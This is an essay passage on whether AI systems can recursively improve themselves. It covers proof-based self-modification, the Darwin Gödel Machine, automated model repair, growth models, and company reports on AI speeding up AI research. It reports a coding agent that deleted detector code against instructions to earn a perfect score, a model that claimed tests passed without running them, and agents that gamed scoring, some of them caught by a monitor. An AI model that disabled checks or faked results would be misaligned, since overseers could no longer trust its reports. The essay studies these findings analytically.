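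A parent can prove that a child is trustworthy if the child uses weaker axioms. But each generation can then prove less than the last, and eventually there are no axioms left to give up. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found stranger ways around the obstacle. In one, each generation trusts the next only if a number that none of the agents knows is above zero, and the number falls by one each time. The number can start arbitrarily large, so the line of agents can be arbitrarily long. It's unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number. Another construction works only if the agent believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which few mathematicians would accept.

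A more natural way around the obstacle is for the agent to settle for being nearly sure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Even so, small doubts can add up over many steps. If an agent is 99% confident that each new version will keep its goals, and the risks are independent, it can be only about 37% confident that all of the next hundred versions will.

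In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the system even as it changes. For example, a machine might have to prove only that a change won't delete its backup copy. That seems much more practical than proving that the change will make the machine more intelligent, but it wouldn't show whether the machine's estimates had improved.

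### Testing a changed version

The self-modifying systems that people have built rely mostly on testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proof with an experiment. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
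2. Have the parent study the records of its own test results and propose one new feature for itself.
3. Have it write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and giving more to those that do well.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on the main test, the best agent was much better than the original. Zhang and colleagues also tried other language models in the agent that did best on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages.

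| Test | Language model | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

These language models are now several generations old, so the gains are more informative than the scores. The agent that did best on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so its improvements carried over to a second test. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every change, instead of letting improved agents change themselves, the gains soon tapered off, so self-modification did contribute to the gains.

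But the changes were to the agent's tools and working methods. It learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The language model's weights didn't change, and neither did the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. If the language model was prone to anchoring at the start, it was just as prone at the end, though a better program around it might have reduced the harm.

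The archive matters because some changes that lower an agent's score at first lead to better agents later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only its top scorer would have abandoned that line and never reached the best agent.

Small improvements are also hard to detect by testing. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance can easily move a score by seven points either way. That hardly matters if a repair raises the score from 20% to 50%, but to be reasonably sure of a rise from 50% to 52%, a tester would need to run about 5,000 randomly chosen tasks on each version. The effect of anchoring on a machine's overall performance might well be that small. A machine that tested hundreds of small repairs on 200 tasks would reject many useful ones and accept some that scored well only by chance.

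### How a perfect score can mislead

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to repair a specific flaw. When a task became long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a command and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers' program inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

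One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector could no longer find anything and the model could go on inventing results. Another agent had partly solved the problem by deleting claims about tools that nobody had used, but it scored only 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have wrongly favored the first agent.

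This didn't require any intent to deceive, because the system kept whatever scored well, and disabling the detector was easier than fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when they left it visible. A machine that repairs itself may have written its own tests, so it could hardly hide them from itself.

### Later systems

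Some related systems can also change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can modify their own procedure for making modifications. This is closer to Schmidhuber's design, but a bad change can damage the system's ability to repair it.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, which should help with changes whose benefits appear only later. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a programming task, without waiting for a separate round of testing.

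### Repairing another model and repairing oneself

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment also used tests, but unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, they changed a small model's weights. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, retrain the model for about half an hour, and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions.

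For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also helped on a test the agents did not know about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a single test did not produce results that carried over, so the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to do something harmful).

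The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The researchers were 28 specialists who had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts for each failure, so luck probably contributed.

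Chen and colleagues found that a few of the agents tried to cheat, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers caught these cases with a second AI system that read the agents' code and reasoning, and they warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection might succeed.

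In all this work, one model repairs another, usually a much weaker one, but the repairer doesn't have to be more capable than the model it repairs. In a further trial, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on one general index. The early version had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

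This makes self-repair more plausible, because a machine can work on a copy of itself and discard the copy if the repair fails. A model may also be able to provide some of the training material for its own repair. The rules forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained the flawed model on its own outputs, after sorting or altering them.

But people had already found the flaws. They chose the ten failures, picked models that clearly had them, and validated the tests by hand. A machine that repairs itself has to find its own flaws, and Chen and colleagues concede that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no test. If the machine also judges the results, it may miss a fault it shares with the copy. For example, a machine that rates an anchored estimate as reasonable could pass a copy that still anchors.

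Chen and colleagues were also trying to change how the models behaved without reducing their ability, whereas the argument from flaws depends on repairs that increase it. A model that hallucinates less and admits when it is unsure might well do better work, but they did not measure that. They used the three tests of general ability to check for damage, and after every repair, at least one score was lower than before.

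## Whether improvement continues or stalls

Suppose that a machine can find its flaws, repair them and check the repairs. Even so, it can't keep improving this way, because sooner or later it will run out of flaws. In the toy model, a faithful copy of a human brain has a capacity of 100, loses 20% of it to flaws and performs at 80. If each round of repairs halves the remaining loss, its performance will rise to 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75. After *n* rounds it will be

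100 − 20 / 2ⁿ

which gets closer and closer to 100 but never reaches it. The exceptional person in the same model performs at 104.5, so the machine could improve forever and never catch up.

Faster repairs don't change this. Suppose the first round takes a year, and the machine gets so good at the work that each later round takes a quarter as long as the one before. It would gain 10 points in the first year, then improve at a rate of 20 points a year, then 40, then 80. This is accelerating recursive self-improvement, but it would end after 16 months, with the machine just short of 100.

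To get past 100, the machine needs more capacity, such as a larger memory or methods that no human brain uses. Removing its flaws may help it find these, since a mind that performs at 97.5 is probably a better engineer than one that performs at 80. Its progress after that depends on how much harder each further gain is to find.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom expresses this as a ratio, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, takes as the starting point for a critique:

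rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the system works on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and growth will speed up unless recalcitrance rises too. Benthall points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities, so the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is an aid to thinking and can't predict anything by itself.

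A slightly more specific version shows what is at stake. Write *I* for intelligence, and suppose that optimisation power grows in proportion to *I*ᵃ and recalcitrance in proportion to *I*ᵇ. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*ᵖ, where *p* = *a* − *b*

The left side is the speed at which intelligence grows, and *c* sets the overall pace. There are three cases:

- If *p* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as the system improves, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Nothing real can do that, so in practice growth would accelerate until something outside the formula stopped it.
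- If *p* is exactly 1, the system grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth.
- If *p* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls, but intelligence still rises without limit.

A true ceiling differs from all three because the system can never pass it. Every system in the table starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year. The system in the last row has a ceiling of 1.5 and closes the same share of the remaining gap each year, much like the machine that halves its flaws.

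| Growth | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1.5 | 4.0 | 16 | Infinite in year 20 |
| *p* = 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 148 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 12 |
| *p* = −1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling at 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.50 |

Suppose the best humans are at 1.3. The system passes them after about two and a half years if *p* is 1.5, and after about three and a half if *p* is −1. Even the system with a ceiling passes them after about four and a half years. So the value of *p* greatly affects how far the machine gets in 50 years but hardly affects whether it overtakes people. Evidence that improvement slows down therefore doesn't refute the claim that a machine could be more intelligent than any human. A ceiling below 1.3 would refute it, and so, for practical purposes, would a *c* so small that passing 1.3 took thousands of years.

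### Chalmers on proportional gains

Chalmers's argument for AI++ relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the new system can build one at least 10% more intelligent again, and enough repetitions lead to systems that exceed human intelligence by any given amount.

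He considers three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles concern the range of possible minds. Much greater intelligence may be impossible or unreachable from our starting point, or progress toward it may bring diminishing returns. Correlation obstacles arise if machines become ever better at designing machines without improving at other things, such as medicine or law. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters described earlier, such as disasters and disinclination, which stop systems from using an ability they have.

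Chalmers responds to the diminishing returns objection by arguing that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in results. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, which the average person could not do, even though the gap in ability between them is small on any scale that includes mice. This is a fair point, but Turing also had centuries of mathematics to build on, and other logicians were close to similar ideas, so we can't credit the whole difference to his brain.

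Improvement with diminishing returns can also either level off or continue without limit. Suppose that one machine's successive generations improve by 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. They will approach a ceiling about 21% above the starting point. Another machine's generations improve by 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, where each figure is 10% divided by the number of the generation. They pass 30% above the starting point in the eighth generation and keep rising without limit, though it takes more than 600 generations to double the original level. The two machines' records are identical for the first two generations, so an observer who saw returns diminish over that period could not yet tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone where.

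Self-improvement must have a limit, because matter and energy are finite. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) reviews physical and logical limits on what any program can compute. He also proposes a convergence theory, in which self-improving systems that start from different programs would eventually arrive at much the same design. We should expect this if there is a best possible design, and improvement would stop once a system reached it. But the physical limits on computing are far beyond anything a brain does, and the best possible design could also be far beyond it. These limits rule out endless improvement, but they are hardly a reason to doubt that a machine could become somewhat better than people.

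### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats the question as one about investment. A mind can use its ability to think to get more computing power or better ways of thinking, which in turn increase that ability. He calls the resulting gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Suppose each improvement enables the mind to make another *k* times as large. An initial gain of 1 then leads to gains of *k*, *k*², *k*³ and so on. Including the initial gain, the total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Improvement that dwindles because *k* is below 1 can therefore still multiply the original gain several times, so an explosion and no further progress are not the only possible outcomes.

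Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that returns on improving intelligence don't collapse near the human level. Natural selection kept producing more capable brains without taking longer and longer for each step, and the last stretch, from something like a chimpanzee to a person, brought by far the largest practical results. If intelligence had become sharply harder to improve in that range, we would expect human evolution to have slowed down. This is some evidence against a ceiling just above chimpanzees, but weaker evidence about what lies above people. Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger as language and social life made intelligence more useful, which would hide any increase in difficulty. The gains in intelligence were also never reinvested, since smarter apes did not make natural selection any better at improving brains.

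### What a mind can learn by editing itself

Recalcitrance may well rise with intelligence, because a system will make the easy improvements first. Benthall considers the case where optimisation power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence. A mind ten times as intelligent then puts roughly ten times the effort into overcoming ten times the resistance, so its speed of improvement settles at a constant. Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion, which seems right, since intelligence would grow by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. The system would still eventually surpass every human if this growth continued.

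He then looks for a more specific limit by considering prediction, which almost every goal requires. On his account, there are four ways to become better at predicting:

- More accurate calculation. A system can't do better than a perfect application of the rules of probability.
- Faster calculation. The hardware sets the maximum speed, however good the program is.
- Better starting assumptions, or priors. In Benthall's model these are by definition whatever the system believes independently of its data, so it has no intelligent way to revise them.
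- Better data. There is no fixed limit here, but the system has to get data from the world, and can't produce them just by changing itself.

In the earlier medical example, a doctor who says 90% when the right answer is about 9% has much to gain from better reasoning. But once he says 9%, further self-improvement won't make him more certain, because the evidence doesn't justify it. A second positive result from an independent test would raise the figure to about 50%, but he can get that result only by testing the patient again.

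Removing cognitive biases belongs mostly in the first of Benthall's categories, so his argument reaches the same conclusion as the halving example and has the same gap. He shows that accuracy and speed have limits, but not that people are near them. In most subjects nobody can do the full calculation, and a mind that came closer to doing it would learn more from the same data. His claim about priors holds only by definition, since a system can see how well its assumptions work on one problem and choose different ones for the next. Some data are also easy to produce. A program that plays chess against itself or checks its own proofs can generate millions of examples without collecting any from the outside world.

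Benthall's argument is strongest where experiments are slow. Smarter researchers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. He says the argument is not decisive, and he assumes a system that can't add hardware. But it does make it unlikely that a mind could become vastly better at predicting the world just by thinking about its own code.

### Whether human intelligence is general enough

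Another possibility is that some minds can improve themselves without limit but human-level minds cannot. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) calls the level of ability at which a program could do this "universality". He notes that a mind could build its equal without having reached that level. People might create a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might create another, even if none of them could create something better.

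There are three reasons to doubt that improvement would continue. First, a chimpanzee can learn a good deal, but it will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long it has. Humans could have a similar limit and be just as unable to see beyond it. Second, the early AI programs AM and Eurisko, which came closer than most to open-ended learning, worked well for a while and then stopped making progress. Third, the strong inductive biases that make learning fast also restrict what a system can learn.

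Hall also argues the other side. If every search process eventually stalled, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life, and humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite their similar genes. He finds the example of the scientific community most convincing. Individual scientists have poor memories, grow old and can get stuck in one way of thinking, but the community outlasts them, and if one member's assumptions are wrong, another may have better ones. Hall sees no upper limit on what the community can learn. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them, so human-level AI would be enough for universality after all.

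Scientists still have human biases, but science has got past many of them because scientists disagree with one another. A single machine that had removed every bias it recognised might still be stuck with the ones it missed. Copies of it would share its blind spots, so Hall's community would work only if its members differed.

I would not put much weight on his claim that science has no limit, though, because the record so far can't establish it. A process that will stop in a thousand years looks the same today as one that will never stop. Science is also only weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

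Hall expected progress to be slow even if he was right, because the machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists. He predicted in 2007 that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming, which is much of the work of building AI, is one of the first kinds of work that AI systems have taken over on a large scale. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its model Claude writes a large majority of the code in the company's products.

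### The record of science

The AI researcher François Chollet, by contrast, uses science as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he observes that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools, which lead to more discoveries. He argues that progress has nevertheless been roughly steady, even as the number of researchers has grown exponentially, because each field gets harder and every improvement runs into a new bottleneck. He also thinks intelligence depends heavily on its surroundings, so a better brain would achieve little without a better civilisation around it.

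Yudkowsky replied that the researchers' brains had stayed the same throughout. Adding people to a field is a poor substitute for making them more intelligent, since they have to communicate and often repeat each other's work. Better surroundings are also a poor substitute, since a chimpanzee raised among humans doesn't become a scientist. So we can't infer from the history of science what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

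The reply is good, but it doesn't remove the rising difficulty of finding good ideas. Economists measure this difficulty by how much a 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises the rate of new discoveries. Progress speeds up by itself only if that rate rises by more than 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research puts the figure well below that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms reach a similar result if they leave out AI's help with research. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the rising difficulty as one of his main reasons for doubting that self-improving machines would quickly leave humans far behind.

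A defender can accept all this and still reply, as Forethought does, that AI might supply the extra effort itself. People can now try to measure whether it could supply enough.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which AI systems help to find better algorithms, and the algorithms then produce better AI systems. They measure the algorithms by their efficiency, which triples if developers can train an equally capable system with a third of the computing. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

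- how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable
- how much more capable the systems become when algorithmic efficiency rises

If nobody added researchers or computers, progress would accelerate with a product above 1 and slow down with a product below 1. These cases correspond to *p* above and below 1.

For the first quantity, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling research effort triples efficiency. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and find that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by 15% or a little more. One point is about the difference between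 Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

There is hardly any direct evidence about the second quantity, so the estimate is a rough calculation from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over the previous year or so, Anthropic's models had gained 16 points. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold. To reach it, the engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive.

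On these figures, *k* in the reinvestment example would be a little under 0.6. The loop would not sustain itself, but it would eventually make progress more than twice as fast as people and computers would manage without it.

The 9% estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI help probably grew more valuable with each model. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If the gain was only twofold and came in those same 8 points, the rate would again be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but is getting stronger, and that it could cross the threshold soon.

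Two researchers who worked on the paper discuss possible obstacles to an acceleration in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They say the evidence for any one obstacle is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback, and others only for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans.

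### How an acceleration could end

Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues that closely resembles removing flaws, a program uses its chips at 50% efficiency, so an AI that improves it can at most double its speed. The first improvements may come very quickly, but they end once the program reaches full efficiency.

Progress can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work, as Amdahl's law describes. If training a system takes 50 hours of one process and 50 hours of another, and AI can speed up only the second, the total cannot fall below 50 hours. Experiments that need scarce computers, a shortage of good data, or decisions that only people can make could all have this effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of the work than others, which would produce growth spurts.

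*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples and can reach only the lower branches. The Decoder describes a test by METR based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made 82 successive improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast, or about 4% for each improvement. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each. AI agents had made only small contributions so far. That fits the apple-picking comparison if people had already found most of the easy improvements, though better models may be able to find harder ones.

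Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how a self-improvement loop can amplify itself and still run into a limit. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements build on each other while this ratio is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. In his main example, the difficulty rate is 2 at the start, 4 when the system is halfway to the limit of its current approach, and 10 when it is 80% of the way. If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, the ratio at these points is 2.5, 1.25, and 0.5, and the self-amplifying phase ends 60% of the way to the limit. Burtsev doesn't present this limit as final, because a new approach might move it.

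The time it takes to build each new system also limits the pace. If the result is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research people and machines do in between. But Burtsev finds that because companies learn from each other, an industry can be above the threshold even when each company alone is below it.

Acceleration could also continue but cover only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. Machines could therefore become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and improve much more slowly at everything else. This is a practical form of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. Since intelligence here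 means achieving goals across a wide range of environments, such a machine might not be much more intelligent than one without the loop.

### Reports from AI companies

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's measure, its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic derived these figures from its own internal records.

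Even if Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks, research may hardly speed up if people wait for it or spend their time checking its results. According to the Benzinga report, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI in August, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a later estimate by METR, an outside research group that worked with Anthropic from August to October and had access to internal data, unreleased models' results and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in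 research, but says this share is very uncertain.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has serious limitations. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Even a real doubling of the pace could be a one-time increase, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace keeps rising without more people or computers.

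The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls in October, some thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Both figures could be accurate if the model speeds up only some tasks, but people are also poor judges of how much faster they work. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

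People may now be the main bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites Anthropic figures showing that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a human. At that rate, an agent that did its own work instantly would only shorten a ten-hour session to eight hours. An agent that needed less guidance could save far more. The Decoder reports that human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Companies could remove it by letting agents work with less supervision, but the reviewers are there partly to catch the agents' mistakes.

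Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable". The company considers a stall unlikely because, as The Decoder reports, none of its curves have begun to flatten. But growth that will level off often looks exponential until it is fairly close to its limit, so this shows only that Anthropic has not yet seen a limit. The gains it describes come less from removing human biases than from better training methods, more efficient programs and more automated labour, which can all add to a machine's capacity whether or not it has human flaws.
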